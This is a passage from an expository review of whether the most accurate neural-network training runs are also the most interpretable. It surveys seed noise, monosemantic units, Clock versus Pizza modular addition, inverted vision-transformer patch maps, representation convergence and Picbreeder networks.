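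In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this jitter in language models. Over the last 30 checkpoints of one model with a billion parameters, accuracy on a set of science questions varied within a 1.7-point range. They also trained 20 such models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. The benchmarks with the most variation between late checkpoints were largely the ones with the most variation between runs. Averaging over several checkpoints reduced the noise.

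Picking the most accurate run is much less reliable when the validation set is small. *What Broke & Why* (2026) chose checkpoints of a language model using 36 questions, where the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way. On a retest with 500 questions, the peak scores fell by 7 to 11 points, and the gaps between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise. The best version of the paper's training method was still the best of its family.

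The epoch with the best validation score can be almost arbitrary. *A discrete generative model of neuronal spiking activity on microelectrode arrays* (2026) reports four runs of one network in which the selected epoch ranged from 24 to 80, while the validation score, about 0.21, varied by only 0.0015. Picking the peak is useful for ruling out checkpoints from before the plateau. But if the hidden units keep changing along the plateau, as they did during training in Zimmermann and colleagues' ResNet-50, noise in the validation score determines which stage of that change a researcher studies.

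### How much clarity selection can buy

Suppose now that clarity and accuracy really are related across seeds. How much clearer should a lab expect its most accurate run to be?

Put both on a standard scale, so that across runs accuracy A and clarity C each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

C = ρA + √(1 − ρ²) E,

where E is everything that affects clarity but has nothing to do with accuracy. E has mean 0 and is independent of A. The lab picks the run with the largest A out of n. It never looks at E, so the E of the chosen run is still 0 on average, and the expected clarity of that run is

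ρ × mₙ,

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal values. This maximum is 1.16 for 5 runs and 2.51 for 100.

The experiment on attention described below gave correlations of 0.12 and 0.65 between accuracy and clarity. With ρ = 0.12, the most accurate of 100 runs is on average 0.12 × 2.51 = 0.30 standard deviations clearer than a typical run. It beats the median run about 62% of the time and is the clearest of the 100 about 2% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick. With ρ = 0.65, the expected gain is 1.63 standard deviations, and the most accurate run beats the median about 98% of the time. With 5 runs instead of 100, the expected gains are 0.14 and 0.75 standard deviations.

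Premise 3 compares two networks. The chance that the more accurate one is also the clearer one is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 54% for ρ = 0.12 and 73% for ρ = 0.65.

These figures use the correlation with *measured* accuracy. If clarity depends on a network's true accuracy, luck on the validation set weakens the link. Luck makes measured accuracy more spread out but has no relation to clarity, so the covariance stays the same while the standard deviation it is divided by grows:

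ρ(measured) = ρ(true) × (true spread of accuracy) / (measured spread).

For Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio is 0.033/0.149, or 0.22. This reduces a true correlation of 0.65 to 0.14, and the gain from picking the most accurate of 100 runs falls from 1.63 standard deviations to 0.36. Even if clarity followed true accuracy perfectly, the gain would be only 0.56. These figures assume 10,000 validation images. With 1,000, the gain in the perfect case would be about 0.18. A lab would need roughly 190,000 images before luck contributed no more to the spread than real differences do.

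For well-trained classifiers of this kind, the argument for picking the most accurate seed can fail because of premise 4, whether or not premise 3 is true.

### A direct test, with attention

*Is Attention Interpretation?* (Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez, 2022) is the most direct test of whether accurate runs are easier to interpret. It measures attention weights, so its results apply to hidden units only by analogy.

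Each input in the experiments was a bag of 250 items, which were random points in four dimensions, images of handwritten digits, or protein measurements of single cells from breast tumours. The network had to output yes or no for the whole bag under one of three rules: the bag contains any item of an important kind, it contains items of both of two important kinds, or it contains exactly one of the two kinds. The three data types and three rules made nine tasks. The networks give each item a weight, called its attention, and compute the output from the weighted average of the items' representations. People often take a large weight to mean that an item mattered.

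Haab and colleagues built the bags, so they knew which items mattered, but they didn't give the networks that information. They scored each network by the chance that a random important item gets more attention than a random unimportant one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect attention would score 1. For each task, they searched through many network settings, kept the five with the best validation accuracy, and trained each from 100 seeds. This is close to what a lab does when it doesn't know the right explanation in advance.

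| Items | Bag must contain | Rank correlation of accuracy and attention score | Largest spread of attention scores in the top tenth by accuracy | Poor attention, single networks | Poor attention, averages of 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | Any | 0 | 0.74 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Points | Both | 0.50 | 0.69 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Points | Exactly one | 0.65 | 0.28 | 42.3% | 0% |
| Digits | Any | −0.03 | 0.41 | 1.3% | 0% |
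| Digits | Both | −0.01 | 0.42 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits | Exactly one | 0.12 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 0% |
| Cells | Any | 0 | 0.62 | 6.0% | 0% |
| Cells | Both | 0.07 | 0.81 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Cells | Exactly one | 0.04 | 0.63 | 10.7% | 0% |

"Poor" means a score of 0.65 or below. The last column mixes networks with different settings. The correlations are averages over the five settings and already reflect the noise in measured accuracy, so shrinking them for that noise would count it twice.

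On seven of the nine tasks the correlation was 0.12 or less. Accuracy was a useful guide on two of the tasks with random points, and Haab and colleagues note that on some tasks only the most accurate networks reached the highest attention scores. But high accuracy didn't guarantee a good score. Among the most accurate tenth of runs for each setting, the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores was as large as 0.83. No score can exceed 1, so at least one of those networks scored 0.17 or lower, meaning it gave more attention to the unimportant items. In some settings the gap was much smaller, between 0.06 and 0.27 depending on the task.

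The clearest example is the first row, where every network reached 100% validation accuracy but about one in nineteen still had poor attention. (The researchers entered the correlation as 0 because accuracy couldn't distinguish the runs.) When important items make up a large part of the bag, a plain average of all the items is enough to detect them, so a network can answer correctly with nearly uniform attention weights. Among the networks with poor attention that Haab and colleagues plotted, one had almost uniform attention over much of the data.

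This also limits the test, since a task that can't be solved without attending to the right items might produce a higher correlation. The researchers say their results held up when they varied the mix of items, except in extreme cases. A network with useless attention weights might also have a perfectly clean hidden unit for the important items, or the other way round. The selection formula is only a rough fit here too, because it assumes a bell curve, while most runs had reasonable attention and a minority failed badly.

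Haab and colleagues addressed this by averaging the attention of 20 networks. Poor attention disappeared on seven tasks when the networks had different settings. But when they shared one setting, the failure rate stayed at 5.3% on the task in the first row, and 32% of averages were still poor on the second. Some settings fail often enough that averaging doesn't help. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also sensibly recommends reporting how much the individual models disagree alongside any averaged explanation, because the average can hide that disagreement.

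Averaging works for attention weights because they refer to items in the input, which are the same for every network. Hidden units don't correspond from run to run, so a researcher would have to match them up before averaging them.

### How much the seed matters for clarity

If all seeds gave equally clear networks, it wouldn't matter which run a researcher picked. The evidence on whether they do is mixed and depends on what the researcher measures.

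Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, found that changing the random seed can have very large effects on the internal representations of small vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and keep a separate set of activations for each patch. A common way to interpret one is to apply its final classification step to each patch, expecting the patches that show an elephant to score highest for "elephant". They trained each configuration from three seeds. In some cases, one seed produced the expected pattern, another scored the background higher than the object, and the third produced no clear pattern. The networks performed similarly on their task. They also proved that a toy transformer can produce all three patterns with identical outputs, so neither accuracy nor loss could distinguish the patterns in that case.

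*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes experiments with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent data with many units, only a few of which are active at once. Changing the random seed could substantially change how well the best single unit matched a known concept, but the overall trends stayed the same across the ten seeds tested.

Training runs don't always differ much in how easy they are to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) trained language models to have known quirks and tested how easily interpretability tools could find them. Shuffling the order of the training data barely changed the results, while changing the training method changed them a lot. But the runs all started from the same pretrained model, which may be why shuffling made so little difference.

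In the largest study with known factors, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 autoencoders on eight datasets, using six methods meant to separate the factors, six penalty strengths for each method, and 50 seeds for each combination. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. Runs with a good seed and a bad penalty strength often beat runs where the reverse was true. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study of 90 runs, found no design that was best on all five of its datasets.

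These autoencoders learn without labels, so they have no validation accuracy. The nearest equivalents are scores such as reconstruction error, and Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between these scores and disentanglement.

They also tested whether a researcher could use labels to choose the method and penalty strength, then carry the choice over to a new run. They picked the combination with the best disentanglement score for one seed and trained with another. The result was at least as good as a randomly chosen model in 81.9% of trials when the score and dataset stayed the same, 59.6% when only the dataset changed, and 62.1% when only the score changed. When both changed, the rate was 52.7%, barely better than a coin toss. All four rates are for choosing settings, and the test gives no way to recognise a good seed.

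Measuring clarity directly does work. Locatello (2021) reports in a later thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, that factor labels for between 0.01% and 0.5% of the data, even imprecise ones, were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven datasets. By the selection formula, if a score based on a few labels had a correlation of 0.8 with true clarity, the best of 100 runs by that score would be 2.0 standard deviations clearer than average. Selecting on accuracy, with a correlation of 0.12, would yield a run only 0.30 standard deviations clearer.

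## How differently equally accurate networks can work inside

If two networks have the same validation accuracy, it gives no reason to study one rather than the other. How much this matters depends on how different they are inside. The rotated AlexNet and the elephant-shaped hidden layers from earlier show how different they can be, but researchers deliberately adjusted those networks. Networks produced by ordinary training might differ much less.

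### Equal loss, clean or mixed units

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks on artificial data with known features, so they could count the *monosemantic* hidden units, which respond to only one feature. *Polysemantic* units respond to several unrelated features.

The data had 512 features, of which about eight were active in a typical example. A fixed random projection compressed the 512 values into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the original values using a hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units. To score a unit, the researchers switched on each feature by itself and divided the unit's largest activation by the sum of its activations over all features. They counted a unit as monosemantic if the result was above 0.999.

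Networks that differed only in their learning rate, the size of each training step, reached almost the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. The network with the highest learning rate had exactly one monosemantic unit for 503 of the 512 features and two for another five. With low learning rates, many units responded to a large fraction of all the features. The researchers call the losses indistinguishable, but note that the cleaner networks did slightly better. Every batch contained newly generated examples, so the expected loss on new data equalled the training loss, and a validation set would not have helped tell these networks apart.

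Monosemantic units had a moderately negative *bias*, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted sum, while polysemantic units had a positive one. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that a negative bias filters out interference from other features. In 64 dimensions, the directions of 512 features can't all be at right angles to each other, and two random directions typically overlap by about 1/8. Suppose a unit's weights match the direction of one feature, so that its weighted sum is 1 when that feature is at full strength. Eight other active features would typically push the sum up or down by about 0.2. Without a bias, the unit would be active about half the time when its own feature was absent. A bias of −0.4 would keep it inactive in nearly all those cases, although it would also keep it inactive when its own feature was weak.

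The researchers used this pattern to steer training. They started the biases at around −1, so low that no unit activates. Training can't begin from there because small changes to the weights don't affect the output. They therefore added a slow decay that pulled only the biases towards zero, until some units activated and ordinary training took over. They turned the decay off for the second half of the run, so the final network was a minimum of the original loss. With this procedure, even low learning rates produced highly monosemantic networks at a comparable loss. The starting point had determined which of several equally good solutions training found.

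The cleaner solutions did not increase the loss here because the network had more units than features. When it had between 256 and 512 units, the same procedure slightly increased the loss. When the task was instead to recover the absolute differences between two lists of features, more monosemantic networks had lower loss, as premise 3 predicts.

In these experiments, when some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic units kept rising after the loss had stopped falling noticeably. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the network was still learning the rarest features, which contribute very little to the loss. A late checkpoint could therefore have much cleaner representations than an earlier one with almost the same score.

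### Two ways to add on a clock face

Equally accurate networks may also differ in how they calculate the answer. The network described in the discussion of grokking added numbers by representing them as waves. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this method the Clock. They found that some networks use a different method, which they call the Pizza.

Both methods place each number on a circle, like the hours on a 12-hour clock, which are 30 degrees apart. To compute 1 + 3, the Clock method adds the angles, 30 + 90 = 120 degrees, which is the position of 4. A network can't add angles directly, so it multiplies the sines and cosines of the two angles together.

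The Pizza averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies inside the circle, at an angle of 60 degrees and 0.87 of the way to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 120 degrees, which is again 4. On a clock, 10 + 6 also equals 4. The midpoint between 10 and 6 is at 240 degrees, halfway to the edge, and doubling that angle gives 480 degrees, the same direction as 120. All the midpoints for the answer 4 lie on one line through the centre, so each answer occupies two opposite slices of the circle.

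This method needs no multiplication. To double an angle t, a network can use the approximation

cos(2t) ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|,

and a pair of ReLU units can compute an absolute value. The approximation is rough (at 60 degrees it gives −0.37 instead of −0.5), and real networks use a more complicated version. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by trying every possible input, rather than by working out how the hidden units do it.

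The Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint for 1 + 7 is the exact centre, and so is the midpoint for 2 + 8, although the answers differ. This shows up in the scores the two methods give to each possible answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor is 0.87 for 1 + 3, 0.26 for 10 + 3, and 0 for 1 + 7. A Pizza network is therefore less confident when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. It compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when restricted to one circle and 91.4% with three. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of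 the variance in the scores from each single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

The method a network used depended mainly on attention. Learned attention weights vary with the input, which gives a network a way to multiply. Zhong and colleagues varied the "attention rate" from 0, where the network always weighs both numbers equally, to 1, where it uses ordinary learned attention. Above a certain rate most networks looked like Clocks, and below it most looked like Pizzas. The threshold was higher for wider networks, whose other layers can do more of the computation.

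Every run in this comparison reached 100% validation accuracy, so accuracy could not distinguish a Clock from a Pizza. Only 34% of all the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others placed them along lines or in more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of those methods to future work.

### Were there really two methods?

Later researchers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained hundreds of networks and examined hidden units in groups, putting together all the units that use the same frequency. Each unit in the first hidden layer roughly computes

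cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ shift the two waves. If the two shifts are equal in every unit, the group as a whole computes the sum of two points on a circle, and its activations fill a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the activations form a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions.

The shifts were nearly equal in networks with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had published. In the group of units they plotted from each, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, as expected for a disc. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly argues that both kinds of network implement an approximate form of the Chinese remainder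 theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers.

The networks aren't identical, though. One of the original tests measures how similarly the output responds to small changes in each of the two input numbers. A Pizza averages its inputs, so it responds to both the same way. The published Pizza scored 99% and the Clock 33%. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated this test on their own networks and measured the distance between the distributions of results, which was 0.78 for the two kinds of attention and 1.35 for the two most different designs in the study. The test separates the two kinds of attention better than their other measures do, but it can't classify every network. They also found that a few units in the networks with learned attention responded partly to a wave in a + b, as the Clock requires.

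The disagreement is largely about how much detail a description should include. The units of the two networks form nearly the same shape when grouped by frequency, but individual units don't match, even between two Pizza networks, because the size of each unit's shift depends on the random starting weights.

### Recurrent networks with the same training error

In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) report the most systematic measurements of how much equally good networks differ. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, including comparing a remembered value with a later one and tracking a position from a series of movements. They trained 50 networks in each setting and stopped each one shortly after its training error reached a fixed level for the task.

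They compared the networks' behavior by testing each network on sequences twice as long as those in training and measuring how much the results varied. They also compared how the hidden units' activations evolved over time. To compare weights, they matched up the units of two networks as well as possible and measured the distance between the networks' connections.

| Change | Activity over time | Weights | Behavior on longer sequences |
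|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for sparse or low-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

"Feature learning" is the extent to which a network reshapes its hidden layer for the task instead of relying on the random features it started with. A harder task has fewer workable solutions, so the networks' activity is more alike. It also forces each network to move further from its random starting weights, which Huang and Rajan think is partly why the final weights are more spread out. Making a network wider usually reduces feature learning, so they held feature learning constant to isolate the effect of width.

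So the same pair of networks can become more alike by one measure and less alike by another. None of these measures tests whether single units isolate factors. Two networks could have very similar activity over time even if one represented each factor in separate units and the other mixed factors within units.

Other studies of recurrent networks also find limited variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that solutions to each task fell into a handful of types, and in a network with only two units it traced the type back to the initial connections. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports several internal structures for the same task and loss, but the relative independence of the units producing the slowest rhythm was largely the same in every run.

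But ordinary training doesn't find every solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another, penalising each for activity that resembled the earlier networks' activity. The later networks solved the same tasks in other ways and stored the relevant quantities less linearly. They did better than the standard solutions on some difficult test conditions unlike the training data.

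### Vision transformers that favour the background

The vision transformers of Schaffer and colleagues show how large the differences can be in networks people use in practice. Researchers often interpret such a network by applying its final classification step to the activations for each image patch. Most classifiers normally apply that step only to the class token, an extra set of activations that doesn't belong to any patch.

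Schaffer and colleagues compared the average score of the patches on the object with that of the background patches. They called an image *aligned* if the object scored higher, *inverted* if the background did, and *unexplainable* if the two were about equal. They called a network aligned if the object scored higher in at least two thirds of the images, inverted if it did in less than one third, and unexplainable in between.

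| Classifier | Accuracy | Images where the object scores higher | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 91.2% | 98.4% | Aligned |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-1k only | 91.9% | 98.7% | Aligned |
| ViT-B/16, trained with SAM | 92.4% | 6.4% | Inverted |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.6% | 92.2% | Aligned |
| DeiT-S/16 | 90.6% | 1.4% | Inverted |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 92.6% | 63.5% | Unexplainable |

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The first network in the table had extra pretraining on a larger set of photographs, so the second is a fairer comparison for the SAM version because both were trained only on ImageNet-1k. Their training may still have differed in other ways, such as how the developers altered the images. The SAM version is slightly more accurate than either network, but a researcher who read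 its patches in the usual way would conclude that it detects elephants in the patches that show grass.

The inversion isn't caused by a few unusually large activations. When Schaffer and colleagues compared activations by direction alone, the share for the SAM version was still only 8.4%. Models that match images to captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, were inverted in every case the team tested. A network can also be in different regimes for different classes. In the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L/14, images of animals were inverted and images of other things were unexplainable.

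To find out what determines the regime, they trained small transformers on artificial images, each containing a small object patch in a field of random noise. The strength of the noise had the largest effect. Classifiers were mostly aligned when the background varied much more than the object and mostly inverted when it varied much less. But classifiers also varied with the seed, which could override this tendency. The earlier example, in which three seeds landed in three different regimes, came from a different kind of model, one that matches images to paired data, as CLIP does.

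### One optimal rule, opposite patch maps

To prove that all three regimes can have identical outputs, Schaffer and colleagues use a toy transformer that has to identify an object in one patch of a noisy image. Every patch provides some evidence for each class. For each class, the best possible classifier adds up this evidence over all patches, takes the logarithm of the sum, and adds a constant for that class.

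Suppose an image has three patches. For the correct class, the object patch provides 6 units of evidence and the two background patches provide 1 each, for a total of 8. The toy transformer works as follows:

1. Attention adds up the evidence from all the patches, multiplies the total by a number α, and adds the result to every patch and to the class token.
2. Each patch also keeps its own evidence. The object patch now holds 6 + 8α and each background patch holds 1 + 8α. The class token had no evidence of its own, so it holds 8α.
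3. The classification step divides by α and takes the logarithm. The class token gives log 8, whatever α is.

The network's answers and probabilities are therefore the same for every allowed α. But applying the classification step to a patch gives the logarithm of 8 plus the patch's own evidence divided by α:

| α | Object patch | Background patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log 14 | log 9 | log 8 |
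| −1 | log 2 | log 7 | log 8 |
| 100 | log 8.06 | log 8.01 | log 8 |

Patches with more evidence score higher if α is positive and lower if α is −1 or below, and the difference in scores disappears as α moves far from zero in either direction. The full proof shows that, averaged over random images, the network is aligned for every positive α and inverted for every α of −1 or below.

The result doesn't explain why any particular real network is inverted. The toy model has only one attention layer and an unusual classification step, and its loss never depends on the patches' scores. Real classifiers usually don't use the patches from their last layer either, but Schaffer and colleagues found the same regime in that layer as in the one before it, whose patches do affect the loss. These maps are indirect evidence about clean representations, because they show whether a standard tool for reading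 a network works, but not whether the network has a unit for each factor.

### Training runs that turn out alike

Other studies found much less variation than there was among the vision transformers. Bau and colleagues trained their place-recognising AlexNet three times from different random starting weights. The three networks had similar accuracy and similar numbers of units that matched labelled concepts. The concepts themselves could still differ, with one network having a detector for beds where another has one for towers.

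*The Model Organism Lottery* gives the clearest comparison between large and small changes in training. Each of its language models had one of three harmless quirks, such as a belief in false facts about baking cakes. For each quirk, the researchers used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so the quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers. One of their tools for finding the quirk was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

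The activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models that had learned it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating the answers of another model with the quirk. Readability often varied widely between models with the same quirk, and the ranking of methods changed from quirk to quirk. Even regenerating the training data for the same quirk shifted the results.

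The finding that data order mattered little is less secure, because the researchers tested only three orderings and only on the cake quirk. Their tools usually struggled to find that quirk, so there was little room for results to differ between orderings. The study also held the frequency of the quirk constant rather than validation accuracy, so it offers only an analogy for choosing between equally accurate networks.

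### Do better models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make a much broader argument for consistency in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways. For example, a vision model might represent a photograph of a dog as closer to one of a wolf than to one of a truck, and a language model might do the same with captions of those photographs. Huh and colleagues propose that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes a link between similarity and performance as a central claim of the hypothesis, and adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

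The hypothesis, if right, seems to support studying the most accurate network, since that one should be closest to the shared representation, but shared distances between inputs don't determine what single units represent. The plain and rotated networks from earlier have exactly the same distances, so they would count as perfectly converged, even though only one of them separates the factors.

Whether models converge even in this sense depends on the measure. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the whole pattern of similarities between inputs in two models. Neighbour overlap counts how many of an input's closest neighbours are the same in both models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) replies to the hypothesis by proposing an "Aristotelian" version. According to the summary of that paper by Shi, Han and colleagues in *From Plato to Aristotle*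 (2026), calibrating the measures removes most of the growth of CKA with model size, but neighbour overlap still grows. Larger models would then be more alike in which inputs they place close together, but not in the overall arrangement.

Another reply, *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that neighbour overlap collapses when researchers use more test inputs, and inferred that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues think the collapse comes at least partly from keeping the number of neighbours fixed. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 photographs but the closest 0.001% of a million, so the same test requires agreement on much finer distinctions.

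*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models, but 0.864 between models with random weights. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design, and that training makes the models less alike. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the reported agreement may come from chance correlations. These objections don't refute the hypothesis, but they make it a weak basis for expecting two good networks to have the same internal representations.

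### When to expect agreement

Much of the conflict between these findings comes from differences in what each study measured. The evidence for convergence is mostly about distances between inputs or total numbers of detectors, which don't measure what any particular unit does. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes earlier work as showing that the coordinates differ between networks while the distances stay consistent. The evidence for large differences is mostly about particular units, or about tools that read particular parts of a network, so the same pair of networks can show both convergence and large differences.

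How much networks differ in a property also depends on whether that property affects the loss. In the toy transformer, the patch scores could be reversed without increasing the loss. In the toy networks with 1,024 units for 512 features, mixed units were no worse than clean ones. Haab and colleagues' attention weights could be nearly uniform because some tasks needed only a plain average. Kumar and colleagues' image-drawing networks also produced identical output while differing inside. In Huang and Rajan's experiments, the networks' activity became more alike when the task was more demanding. Their wider networks were also more alike by every measure, so spare capacity doesn't always make networks diverge.

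The size of the change between two runs is a less reliable guide to how differently the networks work inside. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, a new training method had a larger effect than a new data order, but Schaffer and colleagues found that changing only the seed could turn a small vision transformer from aligned to inverted. Shi and colleagues argue that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity hold reliably from run to run.

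Suppose, then, that ten seeds of the shape network all reach 98% accuracy. All ten probably keep red squares apart from blue circles in their last hidden layer, because their answers depend on it. But they may not all have a unit for red, and a researcher would have to check each network to find out.

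## Two networks that draw the same picture

People who doubt that good performance implies good representations often cite three small pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred the networks that first drew them. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train new networks to draw the same pictures. The copies look almost identical to the originals, but the hidden units that produce them are very different.

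### Hidden units as pictures

Each network draws a single picture, one pixel at a time. Its inputs are the pixel's horizontal position x, its vertical position y, its distance from the centre and a constant. Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. A researcher can record a hidden unit's activation at every pixel, which gives an image of the unit's response to every input. In most networks, people only see how a unit responds to a sample of inputs.

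The trained networks fit all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 picture, so there is no validation set. The comparison therefore tests whether good outputs imply good representations, not how to choose among checkpoints or seeds.

A Picbreeder user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. A program called NEAT then mutated and combined the parents' networks to make the next 15. The networks started small and grew, because mutations could add units and connections as well as change weights. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from, and they often changed direction when something interesting turned up. The skull's ancestors became symmetric between about the 20th and 36th step, and later came to look like a face and then a skull.

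The evolved networks have irregular wiring, with connections that jump from early units to much later ones. Kumar and colleagues converted each network into ordinary layers by adding units that pass a value along unchanged, so the layered version computes the same function. They then took a second network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture.

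In the evolved skull network, the units' images are nearly symmetric from the early layers on, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 images are distinct, and the remaining units carry copies forward. The trained skull network has a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, and symmetry appears only at the output. The trained butterfly network builds the left and right wings separately. The evolved apple network has separate units for the stem and the body, while the trained one models them together.

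Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight changes how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. Some weights in the trained apple network change the apple's size, but they also change the stem. The published examples are the best ones from each kind of network, and the full set of results is public.

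### Fractured, entangled, unified and factored

A representation is *unified* if the network represents a regularity once and reuses it wherever it applies, and *fractured* if separate parts of the network represent the same regularity independently. It is *factored* if separate parts of the network represent things that should vary independently, and *entangled* if changing one of those things also affects the others.

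A small example shows why the output can't reveal the difference between unified and fractured. Suppose a network has to draw two eyes, at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Let B be a symmetric bump that is positive within 0.2 of zero and zero everywhere else. Two formulas for the eyes are

unified: B(|x| − 0.5)

fractured: B(x − 0.5) + B(x + 0.5).

The unified and fractured formulas give the same value for every x. But changing 0.5 to 0.6 in the unified formula moves both eyes outward, while changing either 0.5 in the fractured formula moves only one eye.

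"Factored" is close to "disentangled", but a factor in the earlier sense has to vary in the input. The skull's mouth has the same width throughout training, so mouth width isn't a factor in that sense, and a DCI score couldn't measure it. The mouth *could* have been wider or narrower, but nothing in the training data rewards a network for having a separate control for its width.

The *fractured entangled representation hypothesis* is that conventional gradient descent tends to produce fractured and entangled representations even when the outputs are excellent. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning is a major cause. The skull's ancestors were symmetric before they looked like skulls, so later changes could build on the symmetry. The network trained by gradient descent was fitted to the finished picture from the start and learned the two sides separately.

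They think such representations may make large models worse at generalising, creating new things and continuing to learn, but they don't claim to have shown this. They leave open whether more data, different designs or added penalties would prevent the damage. They also don't claim that evolution is necessary for good representations, or that good representations are the most compressed ones, since the shortest description of a skull might have no separate control for opening its jaw.

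It is also unclear how the hypothesis relates to polysemantic units. Kumar and colleagues think these units are probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuits. Sheppard and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, say that polysemantic units and other properties that make a network hard to interpret don't necessarily occur with fractured and entangled representations.

### Could the trained networks be tidy underneath?

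A rotation can make a tidy layer look messy, as in the 45-degree example, so perhaps the trained skull network is well organised along directions other than its units. To test this, Kumar and colleagues redrew each layer along its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. This made the trained network look slightly more organised, but still far less so than the evolved one. They also varied weights along random directions instead of one at a time. If the trained network were just a rotated copy of the evolved one, these changes should have had similar effects in both. But they produced orderly variations in the evolved network and meaningless distortions in the trained one.

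If every unit in a layer has the same activation at (x, y) as at (−x, y), then so does every weighted sum of those units. Rotating a symmetric layer therefore can't produce lopsided units, though rotating a layer with separate units for the eyes and mouth could hide that separation.

The units are also unusual, since a single layer can mix sine waves, bell curves and other functions. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained standard ReLU networks on the same pictures. Some units in these networks showed recognisable skull shapes, but with erratic fine patterns on top that cancelled out before reaching the output.

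A more serious weakness is that people judged by eye how regular the units were. Sheppard and colleagues mention a 2026 thesis by Kevin Xu that applies measures such as total variation to the units' images. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a speckled image scores high and a smooth one scores low. It measures only part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by regularity, because a smooth but lopsided image also scores low. Correlating each unit's image with its mirror image would test symmetry directly.

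Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) automated the weight test in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They changed each nonzero weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. A network's score is the share of weights for which the answer was yes. This avoids hand-picking examples, but a weight that barely affects the picture also passes, so the score may reflect robustness as much as organisation.

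### An unfair comparison?

The evolved networks had a large advantage because the target pictures were their own outputs, so a compact network that could draw each one was guaranteed to exist. People had also chosen the pictures, and people tend to like symmetry. Similarly, Do and colleagues call the evidence from Picbreeder limited because people curated the process that produced its pictures.

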